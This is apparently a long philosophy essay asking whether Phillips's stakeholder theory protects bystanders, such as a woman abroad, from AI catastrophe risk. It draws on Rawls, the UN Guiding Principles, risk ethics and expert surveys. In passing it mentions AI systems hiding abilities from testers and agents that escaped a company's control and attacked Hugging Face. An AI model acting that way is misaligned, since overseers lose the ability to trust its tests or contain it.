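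People who did not know when they would live would probably want a limit on the risks that one generation may take with the next. Such a limit would protect future people much better than a share of the company's profits. But it rests on an agreement that nobody has made, and Phillips built his theory on what companies have actually accepted. If he used the veil of ignorance for future people, a reader could fairly ask why it should not also cover the woman on the other continent, who would not know behind the veil whether she would be born in California.

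Without the veil, indirect reciprocity protects her less than it protects people born after her death. It requires the company to pass something on to its successors, and she is its contemporary. To keep the world fit for later generations, the company would have to avoid a catastrophe that ended humanity, and avoiding it would save her too. But a smaller catastrophe could kill her and everyone in her country, and the company could still pass something on to successors elsewhere.

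## What does a company owe to people who are not its stakeholders?

The woman on the other continent would gain little by counting as a contributor, because a fair return would not make her safer. She needs the company to have a duty towards her that doesn't depend on what she has given it. Rawls, whose principle of fairness Phillips adapted, put such duties in a separate category.

### Obligations and natural duties

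In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls divides the moral requirements on individuals into obligations and natural duties. An obligation arises from something a person has done voluntarily, such as making a promise, taking a job or accepting the benefits of a joint scheme. The rules of the institution or practice determine what she must do, and she owes it to the particular people cooperating with her. Rawls thought that the principle of fairness accounts for all such obligations.

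Natural duties apply to people whatever they have voluntarily done. A cruel man cannot excuse himself by pointing out that he never promised to be kind. Rawls remarks that a promise not to kill someone would normally be absurd, because the duty not to kill already exists. Natural duties also hold between people who have no institution in common. Several of the duties Rawls discusses matter here:

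- the duty not to harm or injure another person
- the duty not to cause unnecessary suffering
- the duty of mutual aid, which is to help someone in need or danger if one can do so without excessive risk or loss
- the duty of mutual respect, which includes being ready to give reasons to people whose interests one's actions materially affect
- the duty of justice, which is to support just institutions and to help create new ones when that costs little

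The duty not to harm explains why the households at the well must not dry up their downhill neighbour's spring, even though they have accepted nothing from her. It would also be the AI company's most important duty to the woman on the other continent, if it covers putting people at risk as well as hurting them.

The other duties bear on AI companies too. Mutual respect would give OpenAI a reason to tell Services Australia promptly about the Medicare breach, even if the agency would never have found out otherwise. The duty of justice might require a company to support international arrangements for slowing AI research, like those the July 2026 letter asked governments to prepare, as long as this was not too burdensome.

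Rawls defended the natural duties by asking what people would agree to behind the veil of ignorance. He thought they would choose mutual aid because helping often requires little sacrifice and matters a great deal to the person in trouble. He added that the main benefit, even for someone who never needs help, is the confidence of living among people who would give it.

Rawls also held that people in different generations have duties to one another, just as contemporaries do. So Phillips can leave the veil of ignorance out of his account of stakeholders and still accept that companies have duties to people not yet born. A reader who distrusts the veil can also accept these duties, since almost every moral theory forbids killing strangers.

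### What Phillips leaves to the rest of morality

On the first page of the 2003 book, Phillips writes that business organisations "affect every human life", and he compares their impact to that of history's most powerful emperors. But he limits his theory to the obligations that arise in particular organisations. He observes that moral and political philosophers generally write about all persons in all times and places, and he thinks this makes their theories too broad to account for those obligations. He therefore leaves the question of how companies should treat strangers to the general theories. This is reasonable, because a general theory can explain why a mill must not poison a village even if it can't explain what the mill owes its night shift.

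Phillips's 2004 article replies to Albert Carr, who compared business to poker in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. Carr believed that businesspeople, like poker players, should not be judged badly for bluffing. Phillips argues that running an organisation gives a manager no licence to break society's norms, and instead adds new obligations to the ones she already had. For example, if she may not poison her neighbour's spring as a private person, she may not do it as the manager of a mill.

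However, "society's norms" protect people less reliably than natural duties do. A country might strictly regulate what its factories discharge into its own rivers but care little about what its ships dump off another country's coast. If the AI company's managers only had to follow the norms of their own society, the woman's safety would depend on how much Californians minded endangering foreigners. Phillips would do better to rely on Rawls's natural duties, which people owe to one another across borders, and nothing in his theory prevents this.

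In 2000, Phillips and Reichart were more cautious about the environment, claiming only that reasons unrelated to stakeholders "might exist" for considering it. A reason to consider something is weaker than a duty, because managers could consider the river and still pollute it.

Phillips, Freeman and Wicks (2003) wrote *What Stakeholder Theory is Not* to clear away misinterpretations of the theory before critics could use them against it. One misinterpretation is that stakeholder theory is a comprehensive moral doctrine, Rawls's term for a view that covers the whole of morality. They agreed that a company acts wrongly if it violates people's human rights, but they held that this judgment relies on ideas from outside stakeholder theory. They also denied that obligations to stakeholders always come first, even within an organisation.

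So Phillips's theory does not permit a company to kill strangers. But critics can ask what stakeholder theory adds if other parts of morality protect the people in the greatest danger. *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory* treats the theory's failure to address matters such as the natural environment as a serious limitation.

### Weighing outsiders against stakeholders

Managers still need to know how much an outsider's claim counts when it conflicts with a stakeholder's. In *Human rights as a normative basis for stakeholder legitimacy*, van de Ven (2005) noted that in recent versions of stakeholder theory, a claim based solely on human rights does not make anyone a stakeholder. He also noted that the theory has no criterion for weighing such a claim against stakeholders' claims.

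van de Ven saw that human rights are nevertheless an effective basis for pressing a company. People regard them as universally valid, and the media take an interest in stories about violations. He called this legitimacy "in the sociological sense", which means roughly that people accept the claim as proper, whether or not they are right to.

In Phillips's terms, press coverage can give the victims derivative standing because it may damage the company. Victims whose stories go unreported have the same right but do not gain standing this way.

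Suppose the paper mill has only $5 million to spare. It could spend the money either on a filter that would stop its smoke from giving children in the downwind village asthma, or on making up a $5 million shortfall in the pensions it owes its retired workers. Phillips's rule that normative stakeholders take precedence over derivative ones doesn't cover the villagers, who are neither. A manager who mistook the rule for a complete ranking would put them last.

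Rawls offers no criterion for settling conflicts between natural duties and obligations. He denied that natural duties always outrank obligations, and he admitted that he did not know whether such conflicts could be settled systematically.

An obligation to one person doesn't normally entitle anyone to injure another. Simmons thought criminal conspirators might owe one another a fair share of the work, but even if they do, that doesn't entitle them to rob the bank. Likewise, the mill's obligation to its pensioners doesn't entitle it to keep making children ill. It should stop the smoke and find the pension money elsewhere, perhaps by borrowing or cutting dividends.

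If the children's illness had nothing to do with the mill, the mill might still have a duty of mutual aid. But this duty is limited by how much helping would burden the mill, and the pensioners would probably come first. The size of the harm matters too. If the mill only caused a mild smell in the village one morning a month, few people would want it to miss a pension payment to prevent that.

Suppose the AI company's managers conclude that releasing the system without six more months of testing would wrong the woman on the other continent. The engineer who wants her launch bonus and the customer who has built a product around the system have claims on the company, but those claims cannot justify the release. They do affect who should pay for the delay. If the engineer would lose a $30,000 bonus, the company might owe her part of it anyway, since she did the work and did not choose the delay.

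### Exploited people beyond the company's dealings

Phillips, Schrempf-Stirling and Van Buren answer the criticism about exploited people in a forthcoming paper, *Stakeholder Theory and Human Rights*. In the abstract, listed on PhilPeople, they call the criticism "understandable, but misguided" and attribute it to a lack of explicit reference to the theory's "deeper foundations".

Liberalism, the family of political theories that start from the freedom and equality of individuals, seems to be central to this work. In April 2025 Phillips was due to discuss a draft that combined stakeholder theory with business and human rights, a field that studies companies' responsibilities for human rights. The announcement, Organization and Management Theory's *Essential Conversations in Business and Human Rights (BHR)* (2025), lists questions for the audience, including whether the field rests on liberalism.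 Another is whether rights create positive duties to do things for people, or whether it is safer to treat rights only as prohibitions on violating them.

Phillips could appeal to liberal foundations without changing his 2003 position. If everyone has rights because everyone is free and equal, exploited people have rights against a company whether or not they have contributed to it. This would explain the source of the duties that Phillips had already placed outside stakeholder theory. His position would change only if he concluded that having such rights makes a person a stakeholder. Everyone would then be a stakeholder of every company, which he had said would make the term empty. The abstract attributes the criticism to missing references to the foundations, rather than to a faulty test of who counts as a stakeholder, so the 2003 tests probably still apply.

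The criticism is about exploited people, and exploiting someone usually means taking unfair advantage of what she supplies, such as a miner's labour. The AI company makes no such use of the woman on the other continent. A defence of stakeholder theory that showed only how to include exploited workers would not cover her, but an argument from universal rights would.

An earlier article by Phillips, *Ethics and Network Organizations* (2010), describes how companies in long supply chains can deny responsibility for distant people by citing a lack of connection, control or knowledge, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. A company can reasonably cite a lack of connection when someone demands a fair return, but not when someone complains of harm, just as a driver who runs over a stranger is not excused because they had never met.

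Lack of control and ignorance are better excuses, but leading AI companies would have trouble using them. Their own warnings make it hard for them to plead ignorance. OpenAI did lose control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it had chosen to test their hacking ability, so it was also responsible for containing them.

### Can a company have a natural duty?

Rawls presents the natural duties as principles for individuals, and some people doubt that a company can have moral duties at all. Friedman argued in his 1970 essay that only people can have responsibilities, and that a corporation, as an artificial person, has artificial responsibilities at most.

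Phillips replies in the 2004 article that organisations can bear moral obligations because they can bear legal ones. This doesn't follow. Maritime law allows a creditor to sue a ship, but nobody thinks the ship has done wrong by not paying.

Phillips's own principle supports a better argument. A company incurs an obligation of fairness only if it accepts a benefit willingly and knowingly, so a company with such obligations must, unlike a ship, be capable of something like knowledge and choice. A company has procedures for gathering information and comparing options, and it may reach a decision that no individual manager would have made alone. If it can knowingly accept an engineer's overtime, it can also knowingly endanger a stranger, so anyone who agrees with Phillips that companies have obligations of fairness can hardly deny that they have a duty not to harm.

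*Corporations and Human Rights Obligations* (2016) also bases its argument on agency. It holds that transnational companies are moral agents, responsible for their policies and practices. The excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Corporations & human rights obligations* (2016) argues that these companies can either ignore human rights or build protections into their international operations. It is reasonable to blame a company for choosing badly largely because it has this choice.

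A follower of Friedman can reject both arguments and say that talk of a company's duties is shorthand for the duties of the people in it. The woman would still have a claim against the directors who approved the release and the staff who carried it out, because people keep their duty not to harm others when they take a job.

But the claim would be harder to press. If 400 people worked on the system, each could say that her part was small and that the release would have gone ahead without her. The claim might also disappear over time. Suppose a company injures people in a village and, 20 years later, every responsible employee has left. If the company itself has a duty to make up for the harm, the villagers can still ask it for compensation. If only the employees ever had the duty, the villagers would have to look for the former managers, even though the company may still have the money it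 saved.

The duty not to harm raises fewer difficulties for a company than the duty of mutual aid. A manager who gives shareholders' money to distant strangers has to answer Friedman's complaint that the manager is spending other people's money. It is also unclear what loss would be excessive for a company worth a trillion dollars. But shareholders have no right to profits from injuring people. Since Goodpaster's version of the shareholder view also limits harm, both sides of the stakeholder dispute can agree that the company must not harm the woman.

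### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the closest thing to an official statement of what companies owe to everyone. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, led the work on them. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy.

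To respect human rights, in this sense, a company must avoid infringing them and must deal with any harm to them in which it is involved. This responsibility applies wherever the company operates and goes beyond obeying local law. It extends to people who have contributed nothing to the company and have no power over it. The responsibility resembles Rawls's duty not to harm, but it also covers rights such as privacy, which a company can violate without injuring anybody.

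Under the Guiding Principles, a company should avoid causing harm and also try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through its business partners, even if it did not contribute to that harm. It should look for actual and potential effects on human rights, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and tell people what it has done. For an AI company, this would mean examining a system's dangers to people outside the company before releasing it. The company should also consult groups the system might affect.

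The UN's interpretive guide to the principles defines "stakeholder" much as Freeman does, so the woman is a stakeholder under the UN's definition but not under Phillips's. The difference is mostly one of wording, as long as Phillips accepts that companies must not violate her rights.

The Guiding Principles partly fill van de Ven's gap. Under them, a company that cannot deal with every harm to human rights at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would come first on both counts. This ranking covers only harms to human rights, so the mill can't use it to compare a child's asthma with a shareholder's dividend, although the responsibility to respect rights doesn't give way to profit.

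Under the official commentary, a company's support for human rights in one place does not make up for failing to respect them elsewhere. An AI company could not, for example, excuse endangering the woman by giving free software to her country's hospitals.

The Guiding Principles create no new international law, and the woman could not sue the company for breaching them. Ruggie based companies' responsibility to respect human rights mainly on what society expects of business, and he pointed out that companies that fail to meet this expectation are judged by the public. This realistically explains why many companies comply. But it is a weak explanation of why they ought to, for the same reason as Phillips's appeal to society's norms, because the public may expect too little of companies or may not be paying attention. *Corporations and Human Rights Obligations* offers a firmer basis. If a company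 can choose whether to respect the woman's rights, it has a moral obligation to respect them even when nobody expects it to.

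## Does the duty not to harm rule out exposing people to risk?

Phillips leaves outsiders to general duties, chiefly the duty not to harm. But so far the AI company has only created a chance that the woman on the other continent will die, and it may never harm her. If the duty covers only harm that actually happens, a company that risks her life without harming her has done nothing wrong, but if it covers every chance of harm, almost everyone breaks it every day.

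### Why a ban on all risk fails

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, shows why a decision to expose people to risk can't be judged by its outcome alone. In his example, an engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse. The bridge holds, so if only the outcome counted, her decision was right, which hardly anyone would accept. Judging by outcomes would also give her no guidance, because she has to decide before she knows the outcome.

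A ban on all risk fails because it would forbid ordinary activities like driving. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that she will kill one of its residents. If the residents' right not to be killed ruled out any increase in that chance, no one would be allowed to drive there.

Nozick saw a difficulty with applying the right only above some probability of harm, such as one in a million. The traditional theory of rights sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, since it holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Setting a minimum probability for uncertain harms therefore seems arbitrary. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm is different from a small harm, but he thinks any cut-off would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

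He proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can sometimes override it. The problem is then to find out which ones can. On this approach, the AI company has to justify putting this particular woman at risk, and showing that the world as a whole will gain is not enough.

### A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone

Suppose the company wants to release a system that has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people within a year and will otherwise be very useful. Each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying from it, and the expected number of deaths is 80 million. The 1 per cent is invented for the example.

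The figure of 80 million deaths is an average of two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which everybody does. Averages are a good guide when chance evens out. If a seat-belt law cuts expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year. But Hansson points out that chance does not even out in a gamble taken only once. So the average alone does not show that the release is as bad as killing 80 million people for certain, though it would be strange to ignore it.

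Regulators of dangerous industries have had to decide what risks they will allow. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out its framework in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, explains how the framework works. If a risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is broadly acceptable, following good practice is usually enough. In between, the operator must take every further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

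Risktec, a safety consultancy, lists the limits that hazardous industries generally use. A member of the public should bear at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and a worker at most 1 in 1,000. A risk of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both.

| Yearly risk of death to each person | Expected deaths if 8 billion people bear it | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 times the limit for the public |
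| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | The limit for the public |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Broadly acceptable |

The release is 100 times over the limit this test sets. Even if the same 1 per cent were spread evenly over five years, each year's share would be 20 times the limit.

The last row shows that these limits are a poor fit for worldwide disasters. If a chemical plant imposes a one-in-a-million annual risk of death on each of 5,000 neighbours, the expected toll is one death every 200 years. If an AI system imposes the same risk on everybody at once, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. HSE considers the number of people who might die together separately, as "societal risk". Its guidance assumes that an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. That rule wasn't designed for 8 billion deaths, but extending it that far would make the release look far worse than the factor of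 100 suggests. However, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

The company could rarely use cost as an excuse either. HSE valued the avoidance of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. If the risk were only 1 in 10,000, a delay that halved it would avoid 400,000 expected deaths, worth £660 billion at that price, so the company could hardly call a £2 billion delay disproportionate.

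### Consent

Consent can make it permissible to put someone at risk, as it does in surgery. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge that has started to lift. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passenger, who has his family with him, and the passenger says no. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives may depend on what the company releases.

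Requiring everybody's consent would not work as a general rule. Out of 8 billion people, somebody would refuse, so the rule would forbid the release even if the risk were one in a trillion. Hansson notes that under such a rule, neighbours could veto each other's coal fires and cars, which would produce "a society of stalemates".

One alternative is to ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Hansson doubts that this question has an answer, because reasonable people follow different rules when they face risk. A cautious person would turn down the 1 per cent gamble, while someone who expected AI to cure her illness might take it.

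Häggström prefers collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be much better than the present situation. But it would not help the woman if only Americans voted, and even in a worldwide vote, a majority that expected to gain from AI could accept the risk on behalf of a minority that did not expect to.

### Fair exchange of risks

Hansson begins his own proposal by rejecting the idea that a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits exceed it. Under that rule, a factory could make its neighbours ill as long as the rest of the country gained enough. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, because it would forbid driving near pedestrians who gain nothing from the trip.

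But the pedestrian may drive too. She may also live near a factory whose product she never buys, while people far away live near the factory that makes something she uses. People exchange risks and benefits like this all the time, often through long chains. Hansson therefore asks whether the whole arrangement benefits each person. He also requires it to be fair, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class, as long as people in that class were slightly better off than they would be outside society. His final rule allows others to expose a person to a risk only within an "equitable social system" of taking risks, and only if she gains from that system.

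This test does not automatically forbid the release. Suppose the woman is 40 and would otherwise live another 40 years. A 1 per cent chance of dying this year shortens her life expectancy by about five months. If new medicines from a successful release would give her two extra years, the risk is to her advantage, at least if we ignore that her children would die with her. The risk is not to her advantage if the medicines will never reach her country.

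Even if she would gain on balance, the company may be exposing her to more risk than necessary. If six more months of testing would halve the danger and delay the medicines by six months, a healthy 40-year-old would lose very little by waiting. An equitable system would hardly make her bear the extra risk so that the company could launch first. So the company has to compare the release with the safest practical way of getting the same benefits, not only with having no AI at all.

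Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends starting with who bears the risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. One person can have more than one of these roles, and the company's managers have all three. The woman bears the risk, has no part in the decision, and may or may not benefit. These roles identify her position, which Phillips's tests of contribution and power do not.

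### Risks that go only one way

The woman also imposes no comparable risk on the company. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argues that an accident victim has a right to compensation if her injury came from a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposed on the other party. Pilots endanger the homeowners they fly over, who do not endanger them, so a homeowner can recover when an aircraft crashes into her house. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither can recover for a collision unless the other was negligent.

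Fletcher used the idea to explain the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a landowner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay, although building the reservoir was lawful. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in textile country, where many people had reservoirs and each endangered the others.

AI companies endanger one another, much as pilots in the same airspace do, but the woman is like the homeowner below. If she were injured, Fletcher's rule would entitle her to compensation unless the company had an excuse, and it would struggle to claim ignorance as one.

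The rule is less useful for deciding whether the release should happen at all. Fletcher was explaining who should pay for accidents, including those caused by reasonable activities that a court would not stop. Compensation would also be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity in itself and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. Neither helps the company much, because it can delay the release while the woman cannot get away from the risk, and because the company will collect most of the profits even if she gains something too.

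### Judging before or after the outcome

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares individuals' complaints one against another without adding them up, so a million people's headaches cannot outweigh one person's death.

When an action exposes people to risk, the result depends on whether one compares their complaints before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a new road would save each of a million people ten minutes a day and will almost certainly kill one of them, though nobody knows which. Before the road opens, each person faces a one-in-a-million risk of death in return for a shorter journey, and nobody has much of a complaint. Afterwards, one person is dead and the rest have saved some time, so the dead person's complaint is by far the strongest. Johann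 Frick has developed *ex ante* contractualism, which compares people's prospects beforehand. *Ex post* contractualism compares outcomes.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma for contractualism. Counting actual outcomes makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, but counting only expected outcomes makes it unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

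In the AI example, judging beforehand gives the woman a complaint based on a 1 per cent chance of death. That easily outweighs an engineer's launch bonus. But a dying man whose chance of survival would rise by 30 percentage points if the system came out now would have a stronger complaint against a delay than she has against the launch. Under the test, 8 billion people cannot combine their complaints to outweigh his. Applied strictly, the test could permit a company to gamble with everyone's life to help one patient. Few people will accept that, which is a reason to doubt the test when a single event threatens everybody.

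Judging the release afterwards avoids this result, because after the catastrophe the patient would be dead too. But if it doesn't matter how unlikely the catastrophe was, the release would be just as wrong if the chance had been one in a trillion, and it would be hard to allow driving, which also risks killing people.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a middle way that would count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. This seems promising, though the result in the AI case would depend on how much weight each received. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a complaint should be discounted according to the objective risk, not the risk estimated from the available evidence. That could matter a great deal for AI, because a 1 per cent estimate may only express ignorance of whether a system, given how it is built, is almost certain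 to kill everyone or almost certain not to. If the system is the dangerous kind, the woman's complaint would be nearly as strong as a complaint against certain death.

Judging beforehand also makes compensation hard to explain. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* version cannot explain why people harmed by a permitted risk should receive anything. If a rule was fair to everyone in advance, it is unclear what complaint the people harmed still have.

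### What experts estimate

Most of the evidence on how close the real risk is to 1 per cent is expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 types of AI risk, and experts rated the types they knew about by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

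Assuming that nobody would add new safeguards against AI, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 types at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or developing weapons. The experts lowered this to 12 per cent when they assumed that organisations and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. No type's figure fell below 5 per cent. The experts rated the public and AI users as the most vulnerable, and they held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible.

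These estimates cover catastrophes short of extinction, which could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a catastrophe need not involve any deaths. A 20 per cent chance over five years that 1 million people will die, spread evenly over the world, gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 200,000, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Yet Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That judgement makes sense only if the size of the disaster counts as well as the risk to each person.

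Saeri and colleagues also warn that the estimates may be too high. Their panel was made up of specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and the panellists rated the areas they knew best. Earlier forecasting studies estimated only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, although they used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths. A 0.01 per cent chance of 800 million deaths still amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

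A reader who agrees with LeCun that the fears are baseless will reject all these numbers. Häggström accepts that a risk can be too small to matter. He would not object to a new AI system with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. So he and LeCun disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, but they need not disagree about ethics.

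### Risking everything

Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages. He concludes that the leading companies' race to build more powerful AI is "morally impermissible" while they cannot offer meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone. He doubts that safety tests can provide such guarantees, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and a capable system might hide its abilities from the testers. Testing also requires the company to run the system internally, which may already be dangerous.

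He finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They reported that this was very unlikely but that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. The fact that the atmosphere did not ignite does not show that the decision was right, just as the fact that the bridge held does not show that the engineer was right.

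Häggström mainly wants developers to show convincingly, before a release, that the danger is small. He says that risk can never be zero, so the guarantee he asks for does not mean certainty, which would come close to a ban on all risk. In its guidance, HSE also expects operators of large chemical plants to demonstrate that they have reduced their risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

Others think that the benefits justify some risk. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent. He argues that AI might save humanity from other dangers. If humanity had a 6 per cent chance of destroying itself this century without advanced AI, and AI cut this to 3 per cent but added a 2 per cent risk of its own, the total would fall to about 5 per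 cent, and the woman would be safer with AI.

That is the best argument for accepting the gamble, because it is based on her own safety. But the figures it depends on are hard to establish. The Delphi panel ranked AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks, so AI may add to the dangers that Aaronson hopes it will remove.

Aaronson's 2 per cent limit also has to cover all of AI development. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried its own 2 per cent risk, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases. Aaronson can accept a 2 per cent risk only for himself, and the woman might set her own limit much lower.

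### People not yet born

These calculations count only people alive now. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ (10 million billion) people might yet live on Earth. With that figure, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. But it is not obvious that a company can harm people who do not exist yet, or wrong people who will never exist.

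Derek Parfit described the first difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them, so a decision that changes daily life across the world soon changes who exists. Suppose a company releases an AI system early, leaving the world of 2090 poorer and more dangerous, and a man born into that world complains. The company could answer that if it had waited, his parents would probably never have met. If his life is worth living, the early release has not left him worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the usual understanding of harm, it has not harmed him.

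One reply is that people can wrong someone without making that person worse off. Rahul Kumar, a contractualist, has defended a view like this, on which people can be entitled to certain treatment whoever they turn out to be. Parfit instead proposed that if two policies would lead to the same number of people, the one whose people have worse lives is worse, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. The problem is also less serious when a danger created long ago kills someone directly. If a fault in a system released today kills a woman of 30 in 2090, it takes decades of life from her, even if she would never have existed without the release.

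Extinction would prevent people from ever existing, which makes it a harder case than harm to the man born in 2090, who will exist and can complain. If people who never exist could also have complaints, a couple who decided not to have a child would have to answer one. It seems better to say that they have none, so the duty not to harm, understood as a duty to particular people, does not protect them. Someone who thinks their absence would be a great loss has to explain it another way, perhaps by saying that the end of humanity would be bad even though it would not be bad for the people who never exist.

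Häggström has sympathy for arguments about future generations but now considers them an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone alive by 2030. For most purposes he is right, because the 8 billion people alive today already have a complaint. Arguments about future generations are needed only if the living would accept the risk. Suppose everyone alive were old, and AI offered each of them 20 more healthy years at a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. If they all agreed, tests based on the complaints of living people would give no reason to stop, and the decision would depend on whether it matters that nobody would come after them.

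## Is the treatment of endangered bystanders a reason to reject the theory?

An AI company would probably wrong the woman on the other continent if it exposed her to a 1 per cent risk of death without her agreement. Phillips's principle of fairness does not explain why, because she has contributed nothing to the company. A critic might treat this as a reductio, an argument that a view is false because it implies something unacceptable.

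### The argument in five steps

1. Phillips's theory implies that only stakeholders count morally when a company makes a decision.
2. It also implies that the woman is not a stakeholder.
3. So it implies that she does not count morally when the company makes a decision.
4. But she does count.
5. Therefore the theory is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1, 2 or 4. Hardly anyone will reject step 4. LeCun thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, but he can still think the woman's death would matter. Step 2 might be false of some people, because they wrote text that the company used or because its engineers worry about them. But a small child in a country that has given the company nothing may have contributed nothing and have no sympathisers, and the critic needs only one such person.

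Step 1 is false. In the 2003 book, Phillips writes that stakeholder theory is "far from exhaustive of moral theory" and that many duties and rights exist apart from it. He denies, for example, that the natural environment is a normative stakeholder, but he allows that a company may still have a duty not to harm it unnecessarily, because non-human things may deserve moral consideration themselves. He can hardly deny, then, that a company may also have such a duty to people who are not normative stakeholders.

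Once step 1 is corrected, the argument no longer counts against the theory. Phillips holds that only people whose contributions the company has accepted have a claim to a fair return. The woman is not one of them, so she has no such claim, which seems true. A theory of promising has a similar limit. It explains why a man must repay a friend he promised to repay. It does not cover strangers to whom he promised nothing, but nobody concludes from this that he may rob them.

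Critics do have some basis for step 1, however. The subtitle of the 1997 article by Mitchell, Agle and Wood refers to a principle of "Who and What Really Counts". *Putting a Stake in Stakeholder Theory* (Orts and Strudler, 2009) says that part of the theory's appeal is its promise to determine how far a firm's moral responsibilities extend. A reader who expects this from Phillips will naturally take his list of stakeholders for a list of everyone to whom the company has responsibilities.

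Smart, in *Animals as Stakeholders*, makes a similar argument that is harder for Phillips to answer. Children who work in a clothing factory have no power over the company and don't work there voluntarily. A theory that required either would exclude them, although they are employees, and employees are stakeholders if anyone is. It would not be enough for Phillips to reply that other parts of morality forbid child labour, because the factory also owes the children something for the shirts they have sewn, and his principle is supposed to explain claims of that kind.

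To refute Phillips's theory, a critic needs an example of someone who is owed a fair return but whom the theory leaves out. The woman is not such an example, because she has sewn no shirts and being in danger does not entitle her to a fair return.

Phillips can include the children by requiring only that the company accept their work voluntarily. Smart suggests another repair, which is to ask what the managers would owe the children if the children had taken the job freely. That is sensible because the children's work is real and only their free choice is imagined. To include the woman in the same way, the managers would have to imagine the work too. They could do that for anybody, so the test would exclude no one.

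### Do stakeholders outrank her?

A critic can give up step 1 and object instead that the theory ranks the woman last. In the 2003 book, Phillips says that his distinction suggests "a moral and logical hierarchy for stakeholder groups", with normative stakeholders above derivative ones. A reader could easily add non-stakeholders below both.

But Phillips's hierarchy ranks stakeholder groups against one another, not against outsiders, and with Freeman and Wicks he denied that obligations to stakeholders always come first. Similarly, a hospital's rule of treating heart attacks before sprained ankles ranks only its patients and doesn't permit its ambulances to run over pedestrians.

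The theory might still put the woman at a disadvantage by adding obligations that count against protecting her. Friedman's manager weighs only the shareholders' interests against the woman's safety. A manager who follows Phillips also has obligations to the engineer who wants her launch bonus and to the customer waiting for the product, so the manager may feel more justified in going ahead with the launch.

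But those obligations cannot justify endangering her, just as the mill's debt to its pensioners cannot justify making children ill.

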